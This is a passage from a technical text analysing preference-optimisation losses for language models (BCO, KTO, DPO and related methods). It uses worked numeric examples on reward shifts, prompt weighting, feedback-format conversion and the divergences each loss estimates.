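A shared δ makes BCO sensitive to differences between prompts that DPO would ignore. Suppose the dataset contains the bread answers, with rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, and two answers to another question, with rewards of −2.8 and −3.3. The shared δ is −1.55, and the loss for each pair is 1.66, compared with 1.15 if δ were that pair's own midpoint. For the bread pair, BCO pushes the good answer up with a weight of 0.148 and the bad one down with a weight of 0.777. For the other pair, the weights are swapped. BCO therefore pulls the rewards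 for the two prompts towards a common level, whereas DPO depends only on the gap within each pair.

The shift δ does not fix the common level of the rewards. If every reward in the dataset falls by 3, δ also falls by 3 once it has caught up, and the loss returns to its old value. Without a shift, the cross-entropy would rise and training would push the rewards of good answers back up. The shift makes the loss more like DPO's, so the overall level of the likelihoods is again undetermined across the dataset, although differences in level between prompts are more limited than under DPO.

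Jung and colleagues tested the shift by training StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on the pairs in Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, so that the good and bad answers had the same prompts. For both models on both datasets, the shifted loss had a smaller error term throughout training and a higher win rate than plain cross-entropy. It also beat DPO in two of the four cases, which would be surprising if the benefit came only from imitating DPO more closely.

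### Estimating δ from unequal numbers of labels

Jung and colleagues smooth δ with a moving average during training. The midpoint of the two class means does not depend on the number of examples in each class, but a single average over all the rewards does, so the choice between them matters when one label is much more common than the other. An older edition of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for BCO in the TRL library, describes δ as the moving average of all implicit rewards.

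Suppose a dataset has nine thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, and the good answers have reached an average reward of 2 and the bad ones −3. Subtracting the midpoint of these averages, −0.5, from each reward gives a typical answer in either class a gradient weight of 0.076. Subtracting the pooled average, −2.5, instead gives a typical bad answer a weight of 0.378 and a typical good one 0.011. The thumbs-up answers then have almost no influence on training, even before accounting for their small share of the data.

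Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, correct for this by keeping a separate moving average for each class and taking the midpoint of the two. They present this as a change to BCO, but Jung and colleagues' formula already uses the midpoint of the class means, so the change is better understood as a way to estimate that midpoint reliably when a batch may contain few examples of one class. In a test on 40 users with long histories, their method without separate averages did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning when it had little text from the target user and 1.5 times as much from other users. Separate averages made the method much less sensitive to this imbalance.

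### Gradient weights and KTO's reference point

The effect of δ is clearest when both bread answers have lost 30 nats. These are the weights on their gradients, leaving out the common factor β:

| Loss | A (thumbs-up, reward −2.8) | B (thumbs-down, reward −3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| Cross-entropy without a shift | 0.943 | 0.036 |
| BCO with δ = −3.05 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
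| KTO's curve, centred on −3.05 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

A is a good answer that training has made far less likely, and KTO gives it an eighth of the weight that BCO does. The last row separates the effects of the curve's centre and its shape. Moving the centre of KTO's curve to −3.05 would multiply A's weight by about 4.6, from 0.054 to 0.246. Also replacing the curve with BCO's logarithmic one would multiply the weight by a further 1.8, to 0.438. Moving the centre has the larger proportional effect, but KTO cannot make this change because the code clamps z₀ at zero.

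If every answer has drifted by the same amount, the comparison exaggerates the practical effect, because AdamW, the optimiser Jung and colleagues used, largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient. The small weights do more harm when only some answers have drifted, because the answers with rewards near zero then dominate training.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues report that z₀, KTO's estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, collapsed to zero in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons to expect this when the supervised stage has already used the same desirable answers. First, the policy has little left to learn from those answers, so it mostly spreads out the probability it gave to the undesirable ones and moves only slightly away from the reference model. Second, the policy may make the undesirable answers less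 likely after any prompt, including the mismatched prompts from which KTO estimates z₀, which would make the estimate too low. Jung and colleagues' 2024 experiments on paired data meet the condition about the supervised stage, because they first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then used the result as the reference.

Whether the collapse matters depends on which reason applies. If the policy has hardly moved, the true KL divergence is close to zero, and a correct z₀ would be too. If the mismatched pairs are misleading, the divergence could be large while z₀ stays at zero. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of the divergence.

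There is a more general reason to distrust the mismatched pairs. For answers drawn from any distribution q, the average log-ratio is

KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ)

The average is positive only if the policy is closer to q than the reference model is. In KTO's estimate, q consists of answers to other questions, and training does little to make the policy more likely to answer a question about bread with advice on changing a tyre. The average can therefore stay below zero, which keeps the clamped estimate at zero, however far the policy has moved from the reference model on the answers it writes.

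The two quantities can differ, as an example with two answers shows. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats, but the plain average of the two log-ratios is −0.43, which the clamp would raise to zero. So prior supervised training may hasten the collapse, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

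Ethayarajh and colleagues advise developers in this situation to set z₀ to zero to save computation. They recommend keeping the estimate if the supervised stage used other data or did not take place. With z₀ set to zero, the curve stays centred at zero even when rewards have drifted. BCO's δ avoids this problem without estimating a divergence. It uses only rewards that the loss has already computed, and it can be negative.

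Win rates are the weaker part of the case against KTO. Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH, but in the 2024 experiments they trained both at a learning rate of 1e-6. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's and recommend starting at 5e-6. Hugging Face advises staying below that for most models, so the right rate is open to dispute, but tuning the rate separately for each loss would make the comparison fairer.

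### Good and bad labels from different prompts

The bound compares a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. BCO's loss averages over good and bad answers separately, so both averages must cover the same mix of prompts. Product logs seldom meet this condition. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. A classifier trained on such data can lower its loss by learning to associate code with bad answers.

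The 2024 version of BCO corrects for this by weighting each thumbs-down example by the density ratio p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), where p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) are the probabilities of the prompt x among the thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. Suppose writing makes up 80 per cent of the thumbs-up prompts and 20 per cent of the thumbs-down prompts, and coding makes up the rest. A thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a thumbs-down on code gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After weighting, the thumbs-down data is also 80 per cent writing.

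No one knows these probabilities for real prompts, so Jung and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second classifier that sees only the prompt and predicts which dataset it came from. They convert each prompt into a vector with a frozen embedding model of 137 million parameters, then fit logistic regressions to eight different splits of the data and combine them. If f = 1 stands for thumbs-up, Bayes' rule gives

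p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) = [p(f = 1|x)/p(f = 0|x)] · [p(f = 0)/p(f = 1)]

The method uses only the first bracket, which is correct if the two labels are equally common. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, a classifier fitted to the raw data would make every weight ten times too small. The effect depends on how the code averages the loss. If it averages each class separately, as the formula does, the thumbs-down would count for a tenth of what they should. If it averages over all the records together, the larger number of thumbs-down offsets their smaller weights. A developer with unequal classes should therefore check both how the classifier was fitted and how the loss is averaged.

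The correction also assumes that, for any given prompt, both datasets draw on the same range of good and bad answers. Labels from different periods or model versions could break this assumption, and weights based on prompts alone would not correct the mismatch.

In one test, Jung and colleagues deliberately created the mismatch by taking good answers from one UltraFeedback task, ShareGPT, and bad answers from another, FLAN. They then varied the proportion of prompts that had both answers. At 25 per cent, the FLAN data had about seven bad answers for every good one. KTO and unweighted BCO then did worse on FLAN than the model had before preference training, while weighted BCO still did better, as would be expected if the weights correct the mismatch as intended. But this can't explain why the weights helped most on ShareGPT when more prompts had both answers and there was less mismatch to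 correct.

Another experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in UltraFeedback. A helpfulness score of 5 became a thumbs-up and anything lower a thumbs-down, which left FLAN and question-answering tasks with few good labels. After training StableLM-2-1.6B on this data, GPT-4 compared its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With the shift | 13.75% |
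| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both, using one prompt classifier | 14.60% |
| With both, using eight prompt classifiers | 16.16% |

The shift alone adds 1.57 points and the weights alone add 2.66, which would total 4.23 if the effects were independent. The actual combined gain is 3.98 points, so there is no sign that the two techniques reinforce each other, despite the paper's emphasis on combining them. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from adding the weights to the shift depends on using eight classifiers instead of one. The paper gives no error margins. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, which makes any single step doubtful but the total gain less so. The paper also doesn't explain why its accompanying text gives different figures for the eight classifiers, a rise from 21.59 to 25.09 per cent.

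A drawback of these weights is that they discount complaints about the prompts on which the model does worst. In the example above, each thumbs-down on code gets a quarter of its normal weight, although a developer may want to improve the model's code most of all. Jung and colleagues tried the reverse correction, which reweights only the thumbs-up to match the thumbs-down. It gave the best result on data from Llama-2-7b-chat, but on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data it was worse than using no prompt weights. A third version weighted examples by the entropy of the prompt classifier, which is highest for prompts that could have come from either dataset. This version doesn't favour the prompts of either label, and it outperformed KTO and unweighted BCO.

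The 2025 version of the paper omits the correction, but TRL has kept it. In version 1.12 of the library, Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* offers it as an option for datasets whose good and bad prompts differ a lot. The developer has to supply an embedding model, and by default the trainer fits the prompt classifier to a sample of 1,024 prompts. It also limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10. In the writing and coding example, the lower limit would raise the weight for code from 0.25 to 0.5 and leave the thumbs-down data one-third code, compared with one-fifth for the thumbs-up. The limits make training less vulnerable to a bad estimate but leave part of the mismatch in place.

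BCO is now in TRL's experimental module, where its default learning rate is 5e-7. Hugging Face's older documentation gives 5e-5, a hundred times higher, so a developer who reruns an old script should set the rate explicitly. Jung and colleagues' 2024 experiments used 1e-6.

### Negative examples that are partly good

BCO assumes that a thumbs-down answer is bad. Ma and colleagues study a case where this is often false. To adapt a model to one person, they use that person's past writing as the good examples and other people's writing as the bad ones. But nobody has rejected the other people's texts, and many would suit the target user. Training against them can teach the model to avoid good headlines or abstracts just because someone else wrote them.

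Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest are a mixture. If a share α of the mixture is really positive, its average loss as negative examples is

(mixture as negatives) = α · (positives as negatives) + (1 − α) · (true negatives as negatives)

The first two quantities can be measured, so the formula can be solved for the third. C-BPO puts the result in place of BCO's negative term:

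L = L_good + max(0, L_other − α L_target) / (1 − α)

L_good is BCO's usual loss on the target user's texts, L_other is the loss on other users' texts as negatives, and L_target is the loss on the target user's texts if they were also treated as negatives. Suppose the target user wrote bread answer A, someone else wrote B, δ is −0.05 and α is 0.4. L_good and L_other are both 0.576, and L_target is 0.826. The corrected negative term is (0.576 − 0.4 × 0.826)/0.6 = 0.409, so the total loss is 0.985, compared with 1.152 for BCO.

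C-BPO's effect on the gradient is less simple than "removing" good examples suggests. Compared with BCO, it raises the weight pushing B down from 0.438 to 0.730 and the weight pushing A up from 0.438 to 0.813. Features the two answers share, such as clear grammar, receive both pushes, which cancel under BCO in this example but leave a small upward push of 0.083 under C-BPO. The protection therefore comes from the larger push on the user's own texts, and it extends to other people's texts only to the extent that they share features with the user's.

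The max(0, …) keeps the estimate from going negative, which a real loss cannot do. In a symmetrical case like this one, with α still at 0.4, the negative term reaches zero once each answer's reward is about 0.64 from δ, or 6.4 nats at β = 0.1. Other users' texts then stop affecting the policy unless the rewards move closer together again.

To estimate α before training, Ma and colleagues fit a classifier that tells the target user's texts from other people's. They divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts from the user. If these averages are 0.24 and 0.8, α is 0.3. The estimate depends on how good the classifier is, and one that had learned nothing would give both groups the same average score, making α equal to 1 and causing a division by zero in the loss. The theory also requires the other users' data to contain real examples from the target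 user's distribution. The data doesn't contain such examples, so Ma and colleagues reinterpret α as the amount of overlap in features, which makes the correction a heuristic rather than exact.

The C-BPO paper compares the methods on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, measuring how many words the output shares with the user's actual text. BCO scored slightly higher than KTO on every task but lower than supervised training on the user's own texts, and C-BPO scored higher than all three. In an analysis of users with similar tastes, BCO substantially lowered the log-probabilities of other users' texts, and C-BPO lowered them less. KTO and BCO also did worse when the negative examples came from the people most like the target user, which supports the diagnosis that shared preferences were the problem.

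Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a text suits someone, and the method requires access to other users' raw writing, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy risk. The same correction might help a developer who counts every answer without a thumbs-up as bad, since many of those answers will have satisfied users who didn't click. When users give explicit thumbs-down labels, there is less to correct, and ordinary BCO is the simpler choice.

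## Converting feedback from one form to the other

Developers often have paired feedback but want to use a loss that needs unpaired feedback, or the reverse. This problem also arose in the papers that introduced KTO and BCO, because the standard research datasets contain comparisons or ratings rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Every conversion discards part of what the raters recorded, and some also add judgments that no rater made.

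### What each conversion discards

The simplest conversion splits each pair into two records, labelling the preferred answer good and the dispreferred one bad, so n comparisons become 2n labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this rule in most of their experiments and call it "a naive assumption". In the bread example, B lost to A, so splitting correctly labels it bad. But if the rater had compared B with an answer claiming that bread goes stale because the yeast dies, B would probably have won, and splitting would have labelled it good, even though it advises keeping the loaf in the fridge.

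Splitting a preference pair into two separately labelled answers removes the link between them, so the loss cannot use the fact that one was preferred to the other. The split adds a record but no new evidence, because each label in the pair determines the other. A developer should therefore set aside test data before splitting, or one half of a pair may end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

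Ratings allow a more direct route. HelpSteer2 is a dataset with two answers to each prompt and a helpfulness score for each answer. For the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues converted it into both forms. To train with DPO, they preferred the answer with the higher score and dropped tied pairs, which left 7,221 pairs. To train with BCO and KTO, they took the same answers and counted a score of 4 as good and anything lower as bad. This gave 14,442 labels, 38.65 per cent of them good. Here is what happens to different combinations of scores:

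| Scores of the two answers | As a pair | Labels from the threshold | Labels from splitting the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, bad |
| 4 and 0 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, bad |
| 3 and 1 | First preferred | Bad, bad | Good, bad |
| 4 and 4 | Dropped | Good, good | None |
| 2 and 2 | Dropped | Bad, bad | None |

Only a score of 4 counts as good, so two good answers to the same prompt are always tied, and none of the 7,221 pairs contains two. The share of good labels implies that about 5,580 pairs have one good and one bad answer, and about 1,640, or 23 per cent, have two bad ones. When both answers are bad, DPO trains the model to favour the less bad one, whereas BCO and KTO train it to make both less likely. Splitting each pair into one good and one bad example would have labelled the less bad answer good.

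Neither format records the size of the gap between two scores, so 4 against 0 looks the same as 4 against 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest restoring some of this information by giving more weight to scores far from the threshold. Ties are easier to keep, since a developer who trains with BCO or KTO alone has no reason to drop them. Jung and colleagues left them out of the labelled data only to keep the comparison with DPO fair.

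With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO trained on the thresholded labels did better than DPO on all four of the Llama and Qwen models that Jung and colleagues trained, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a further test on Arena-Hard, BCO scored 31.4 per cent and DPO 29.5 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and BCO scored 50.6 and DPO 47.8 with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each score has an uncertainty of about two points, so the lead is modest.

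KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models, but its weights may have hurt its performance. Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U, the weight on bad answers, to 1.58 to correct the imbalance between labels. Bad answers were already more common, so this setting would worsen the imbalance. It puts the ratio λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) at 0.40, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend at least 1. If "λ_U" is a typo for λ_D, the weights balanced the classes and the comparison is fair.

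Ethayarajh and colleagues checked whether KTO was secretly benefiting from seeing both halves of each pair. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and in one version kept a single answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
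| DPO on pairs | 60.0% |
| KTO on all the answers | 65.2% |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 63.1% |

The 90 per cent intervals are about 3.7 points either way, so these results do not show which method is better. Human judges preferred KTO's answers 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent, a significant difference, but they did not judge the one-answer version. In that version, an answer is still labelled good because it was preferred to the one removed, so the experiment does not show how KTO would perform on labels from users who saw only one answer.

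### Building pairs from labels

A developer with several labelled answers to the same prompt can turn unpaired feedback into pairs by matching each good answer with each bad one. Three good answers and two bad ones give six pairs, some of which share an answer. A prompt whose answers all have the same label gives no pairs, so a log with one answer per prompt cannot be converted.

Converting unpaired feedback into preference pairs keeps only prompts whose answers have different labels. If users approve of a share q of the answers to a prompt, two answers drawn at random have different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50 per cent when q is 0.5 but only 9.5 per cent when q is 0.95 or 0.05. The new dataset therefore consists mostly of prompts that the model sometimes gets right, which are not typical of the original prompts.

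When one answer has a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, converting the labels into a preference pair preserves differences in reward. Suppose that 80 per cent of users approve of answer A and 60 per cent approve of answer B, and that the labels are independent. A gets a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A is therefore preferred in 73 per cent of these pairs, and DPO's optimal margin is log(0.32/0.12) = 0.98. This equals the log odds of approval for A, 1.39, minus those for B, 0.41.

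Pairs built this way follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the log odds of approval as the reward. If harsh users lower the log odds of both answers to a question by the same amount, the difference between them does not change. The conversion preserves this difference, although it discards the overall level of approval. Splitting pairs into individual labels does not preserve the difference, as the case of a three-to-one preference will show.

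### One reference point for every prompt

Pairs are insensitive to harsh users for the same reason that DPO can do without Z(x): both terms are constant for a prompt and cancel. With a single label they remain. Suppose that a user gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(r(x, y) − c), where c is the standard that users apply. The true reward is the implied reward plus β log Z(x), so

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r_θ(x, y) − (c − β log Z(x)))

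The correct reference point is therefore c − β log Z(x), which differs for each prompt. It is low for easy prompts, on which the reference model already writes good answers, and high for hard ones. In practice, KTO and BCO use one value for a whole batch or dataset.

Using a shared reference point can cause a large error. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt has a reward of 1, every answer to a hard prompt has a reward of −1, and c is 0. Then β log Z(x) is 1 for the easy prompt and −1 for the hard one, so the reference points should be −1 and 1. A shared reference point of 0 is wrong by 1 for both, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1. Under the KL-regularised objective, the best policy would match the reference policy on both prompts, because no answer is better than any other. Cross-entropy with the shared reference point raises the log-probabilities of the recorded answers to the easy prompt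 by up to 10 nats and lowers those for the hard prompt by as much.

Suppose a user asks for a sentence thanking a colleague, the model writes ten versions, and all ten get a thumbs-up. They provide no good-against-bad pairs, so DPO learns nothing from this prompt. KTO and BCO raise the probability of all ten. If each version's log-probability rises from −40 to −20, the ten together still have a probability of only about 2 in 100 million, so the requirement that probabilities sum to one barely restricts them. With the reference point at zero and β at 0.1, the cross-entropy on each label falls from 0.693 to 0.127. The policy becomes more likely to repeat the ten recorded sentences and less likely to write others that users would have liked just as much.

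The same problem appears in a milder form when most answers to a prompt are good. Here the approval rates on an easy and a hard prompt are mirror images of each other:

| Prompt and answer | Approval rate | Cross-entropy: optimal reward above the reference point | KTO: net push, from −1 to 1 | DPO on built pairs: optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, better answer | 95% | +2.94 | +0.9 | 1.21 |
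| Easy, worse answer | 85% | +1.73 | +0.7 | |
| Hard, better answer | 15% | −1.73 | −0.7 | 1.21 |
| Hard, worse answer | 5% | −2.94 | −0.9 | |

DPO treats the two prompts alike. Cross-entropy gives the same gap of 1.21 on each, but it also raises both answers to the easy prompt and lowers both answers to the hard one. KTO with equal weights has no target gap. It raises the worse answer to the easy prompt and lowers the better answer to the hard one, although a developer would want the opposite if these were the only answers available.

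The level is still useful information. On the hard prompt, DPO will train the policy to prefer an answer that 85 per cent of users dislike, and nothing in its loss will indicate a problem. A loss for single labels at least lowers the probability of that answer, although it cannot supply a better one.

### A preference held by three raters in four

The loss formulas determine exactly how splitting pairs affects the strength of a preference. The results below are derived from those formulas, not measured on trained models. Suppose many raters compare answers a and b, and a wins 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the two answers make up so little of the policy's output that the sum-to-one constraint does not bind, so training can set their rewards independently.

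DPO's optimal margin is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. After splitting, a has a good label 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent of the time, and for b the shares are reversed. With u_a for a's reward minus the reference point, the average cross-entropy on a's labels is

−0.75 log σ(u_a) − 0.25 log σ(−u_a)

Its derivative is σ(u_a) − 0.75, so the optimum is u_a = 1.10. The same calculation for b gives u_b = −1.10, so the margin is 2.20, twice DPO's. Splitting counts each verdict twice, once for a and once against b, and cross-entropy fits the two answers separately.

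For KTO with equal weights and a fixed reference point, the average loss on a's labels is

0.75(1 − σ(u_a)) + 0.25σ(u_a) = 0.75 − 0.5σ(u_a)

The loss on a's labels keeps falling as u_a rises. The loss on b's labels is 0.25 + 0.5σ(u_b), which keeps falling as u_b falls. The total approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so there is no finite optimum. A majority of 51 per cent would push u_a and u_b in the same directions, but with a slope in σ of 0.02 instead of 0.5.

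| Loss on the 75 per cent preference | Optimal margin | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs | 1.10 | 11 nats |
| Cross-entropy on split pairs | 2.20 | 22 nats |
| KTO on split pairs | None (infinite) | None (infinite) |

The independence assumption is reasonable for ordinary text. Raising an answer's log-probability from −40 to −29 nats leaves it extremely improbable, so the other answer's probability need not fall. The assumption would fail if a and b were the only possible answers. With a reference probability of 0.5 for each, a's log-ratio could not exceed log 2, and cross-entropy with its reference point fixed at zero would reach a margin of only about 1.17. With only this prompt, BCO would still reach 2.20, because its reference point moves to the midpoint of the two rewards.

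A developer could offset the doubled margin by doubling β, but only because each answer here has a single opponent. In general, the share of an answer's labels that are good is its average win rate w against the answers that raters compared it with, and the optimum for cross-entropy is

r_θ(x, y) − δ = log(w/(1 − w))

Cross-entropy learns the log odds of an average win rate, whereas DPO learns the Bradley-Terry reward, so the two can rank answers differently. Suppose four answers have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare only answers with adjacent rewards, judging each pair equally often. The answer with the higher reward wins 73 per cent of the time.

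| True reward | Opponents | Average win rate | Cross-entropy: reward above the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.73 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 |

DPO recovers all three gaps of 1 from these comparisons. Cross-entropy gives the two middle answers the same reward, because each wins half its comparisons and the labels do not record which answer it was compared with. KTO with equal weights gives neither a net push. If raters had never compared the two middle answers with each other, cross-entropy would rank them in the wrong order. The answer with a reward of 2 would have been compared only with the best answer and lost 73 per cent of the time, while the answer with a reward of 1 would have been compared only with the worst and won 73 per cent of the time.

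This matters most when the pairs come from models of different quality. A decent answer that always appeared next to an excellent one will mostly be labelled bad after splitting. If every answer is compared with a similar range of answers, the win rates follow the true order and splitting does less harm. Jung and colleagues found that BCO on split pairs from UltraFeedback and from Capybara, a set of conversations, mostly matched DPO. In real data, most answers appear in only one comparison, so neither DPO nor cross-entropy has a finite optimum for them taken alone. The values in the tables therefore show only the direction in which each loss pulls.

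### The claim that KTO reaches the RLHF optimum

An infinite margin conflicts with a theorem in *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), which states that KTO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO if both weights are 1 and good and bad examples are equally common. The split 75 per cent preference meets both conditions. If *a* and *b* are the only answers, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 and β is 1, then the probability of *a* is 0.75 under the RLHF optimum, but KTO keeps moving it towards 1.

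The proof goes wrong when it changes the quantity to be maximised. KTO maximises the average value, E[v], where each v is a sigmoid. Badrinath and colleagues apply the inverse of the sigmoid, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), to each value and maximise E[Ψ(v)]. Ψ is increasing, so it preserves the order of single values, but not necessarily the order of averages. For example, two examples with values of 0.7 and 0.7 average 0.7, while two with values of 0.99 and 0.3 average 0.645. Applying Ψ to each value changes these averages to 0.85 and 1.87, which reverses their order.

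Undoing the sigmoid also removes the flattening that distinguishes KTO. What remains is

E[Ψ(v)] = (β/2) · (average log-ratio of good answers − average log-ratio of bad answers)

This quantity is unbounded. KTO maximises it when its value function is linear, which was the most harmful change Ethayarajh and colleagues tested when they varied the loss. Badrinath and colleagues then use a result from Azar and colleagues to equate the expression with DPO's objective. But that result applies Ψ to the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, not to a value computed from the policy.

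Their proof also requires the reference points to have the same average over the good and the bad answers, so that they cancel. Since z₀ in theory depends on the prompt, the two sets must contain the same mix of prompts. BCO's bound has the same requirement, which matters for product logs.

The error does not undermine the paper's experiments. Unified Preference Optimization adds a second loss to KTO that rewards measurable qualities, in this case safety and an easy reading level. Across five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the combined method's answers to those in the dataset 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for KTO alone. However, the error removes the guarantee that the KTO part of the method optimises towards the same policy as RLHF.

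### Which divergence each loss measures

If KTO's optimum is not RLHF's, it helps to know what KTO does optimise. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, answer this by treating the good and bad answers as two probability distributions, D⁺ and D⁻. They show that the lowest possible loss is a measure of how far apart the distributions are:

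| Loss | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|
| KTO | 1 − total variation distance |
| BCO | log 4 − 2 × Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| DPO | No known closed form |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an equal mixture of them. In the 75 per cent case, D⁺ puts 0.75 on a and 0.25 on b, and D⁻ does the reverse. The total variation distance is 0.5, so KTO's lowest loss is 0.5, the limit found above. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.131, so BCO's lowest loss is 1.125, the cross-entropy at a margin of 2.20.

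KTO retains only whether each answer is more common among the good examples or the bad ones, because the total variation distance requires nothing more, and it pushes the answer's reward towards plus or minus infinity accordingly. BCO has to fit the ratio of the two probabilities, which is three to one for answer a, in order to measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The equalities assume a policy flexible enough to give every answer whatever reward the formula requires.

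For DPO, Haldar and colleagues offer only a lower bound proportional to minus the total variation distance. As stated, this bound is not very informative, because it is never positive and DPO's loss is never negative. They also simulated the quantity that DPO estimates, using pairs of normal distributions that they moved steadily apart. It levelled off sooner than the other measures, and they conclude that DPO is less suited to separating safe from harmful content. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, that DPO's loss levels off early as the distributions move apart. A language model trained with DPO might still separate the two kinds of content well enough.

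Their own loss, KLDO, estimates the KL divergence between good and bad answers:

L_KLDO = −E_good[r_θ(x, y)] + log E_bad[exp(r_θ(x, y))]

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves this loss unchanged, so KLDO needs no reference point. On the split 75 per cent preference, its optimal margin is log 9, or about 2.20, the same as for cross-entropy. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from a small batch, so Haldar and colleagues keep a moving average of the exponential term. Like BCO, KLDO cannot cancel a constant that differs between prompts.

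Haldar and colleagues also recommend constructing the labels differently. In ordinary preference data, both answers to a harmless question are usually attempts to help, so splitting the pair into a good and a bad example marks a helpful answer as bad. They would instead use a refusal as the bad answer to a harmless question, and a compliant reply as the bad answer to a harmful one. The good and bad distributions then lie further apart, and the labels mean the same thing across prompts. Such data teaches a model when to refuse, but it would not show which of two helpful answers is better.

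### Labels inferred from a few comparisons

All these conversions start from answers that someone has judged. Many developers also have a large stock of unjudged answers, such as supervised fine-tuning examples. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use a small set of comparisons to label such answers automatically. This could save a lot of money, since they estimate that an expert comparison costs $10 to $30.

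Their method, SSPO, uses SimPO's reward, which is based on the average log-probability per token. As the policy trains on the comparisons, preferred answers should start to get higher rewards than dispreferred ones. SSPO estimates the distribution of rewards in each group by placing a small bell curve on every observed value and adding the curves up. It then searches for the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers. An unjudged answer with a reward above the threshold gets the pseudo-label "winning", and any other gets "losing". The policy trains on these labels as if each answer had been compared with an imaginary one whose reward is exactly at the threshold. The threshold therefore has the same function as BCO's δ. If both groups of rewards were normally distributed with the same spread, and winning and losing were equally likely, the threshold would be midway between the two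 means, as δ is.

SSPO trains almost entirely on the comparisons at first, then reduces their weight exponentially to their share of the data. With 600 comparisons and 6,000 unjudged answers, the weight would fall from about 1 to 0.09.

The paper's main theorem concerns the existence of a good threshold. It assumes that the rewards of winning and losing answers are independent draws from two distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that the winning answers have the higher mean. If the means are far enough apart, then with probability at least 1 − α there is a threshold above every losing reward and below every winning one. Far enough means that there are distances t₁ and t₂, which together span the gap between the means, such that

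n · (exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)) ≤ α

where n is the number of comparisons and σ_l and σ_w measure the spread of the losing and winning rewards. With 600 comparisons, equal spreads and α at 0.05, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5 times the spread, so the means must be nine spreads apart.

Real rewards are unlikely to separate that cleanly. Suppose the rewards of winning and losing answers are normally distributed with equal spread, and a random winning answer has a higher reward than a random losing one 75 per cent of the time. The means are then less than one standard deviation apart, and the best threshold mislabels about 32 per cent of the answers. The theorem shows that thresholding works when the model has already learned to tell answers apart with a sufficient margin, and Lee and colleagues fairly describe it as a conceptual foundation for such cases.

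The theorem also covers only the judged answers, while SSPO applies the threshold to answers that come from a different source and respond to different prompts. Some questions have more predictable answers, which have a higher average log-probability. These differences cancel when two answers to the same question are compared, so a policy can rank pairs well and still put a good answer to an unusual question below the threshold. Under the policy in the bread example, A and B have SimPO rewards of −3.8 and −3.0 with β = 2, and a threshold halfway between them would label B winning and A losing. Training on those labels would strengthen the policy's mistake. Lee and colleagues criticise using language models as annotators because an imperfect model can pass on its biases, but a policy that labels its own training data runs a similar risk.

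SSPO's main result is still strong. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SSPO trained on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback's comparisons consistently did better than established methods trained on 10 per cent. This saves comparisons but not data overall, because SSPO also learns from unjudged answers. Those answers come from collections meant for imitation and are probably good on average, so some of the gain may come from the text itself. A developer can easily check this by labelling every unjudged answer "winning" and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

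## Finding and correcting falling likelihoods

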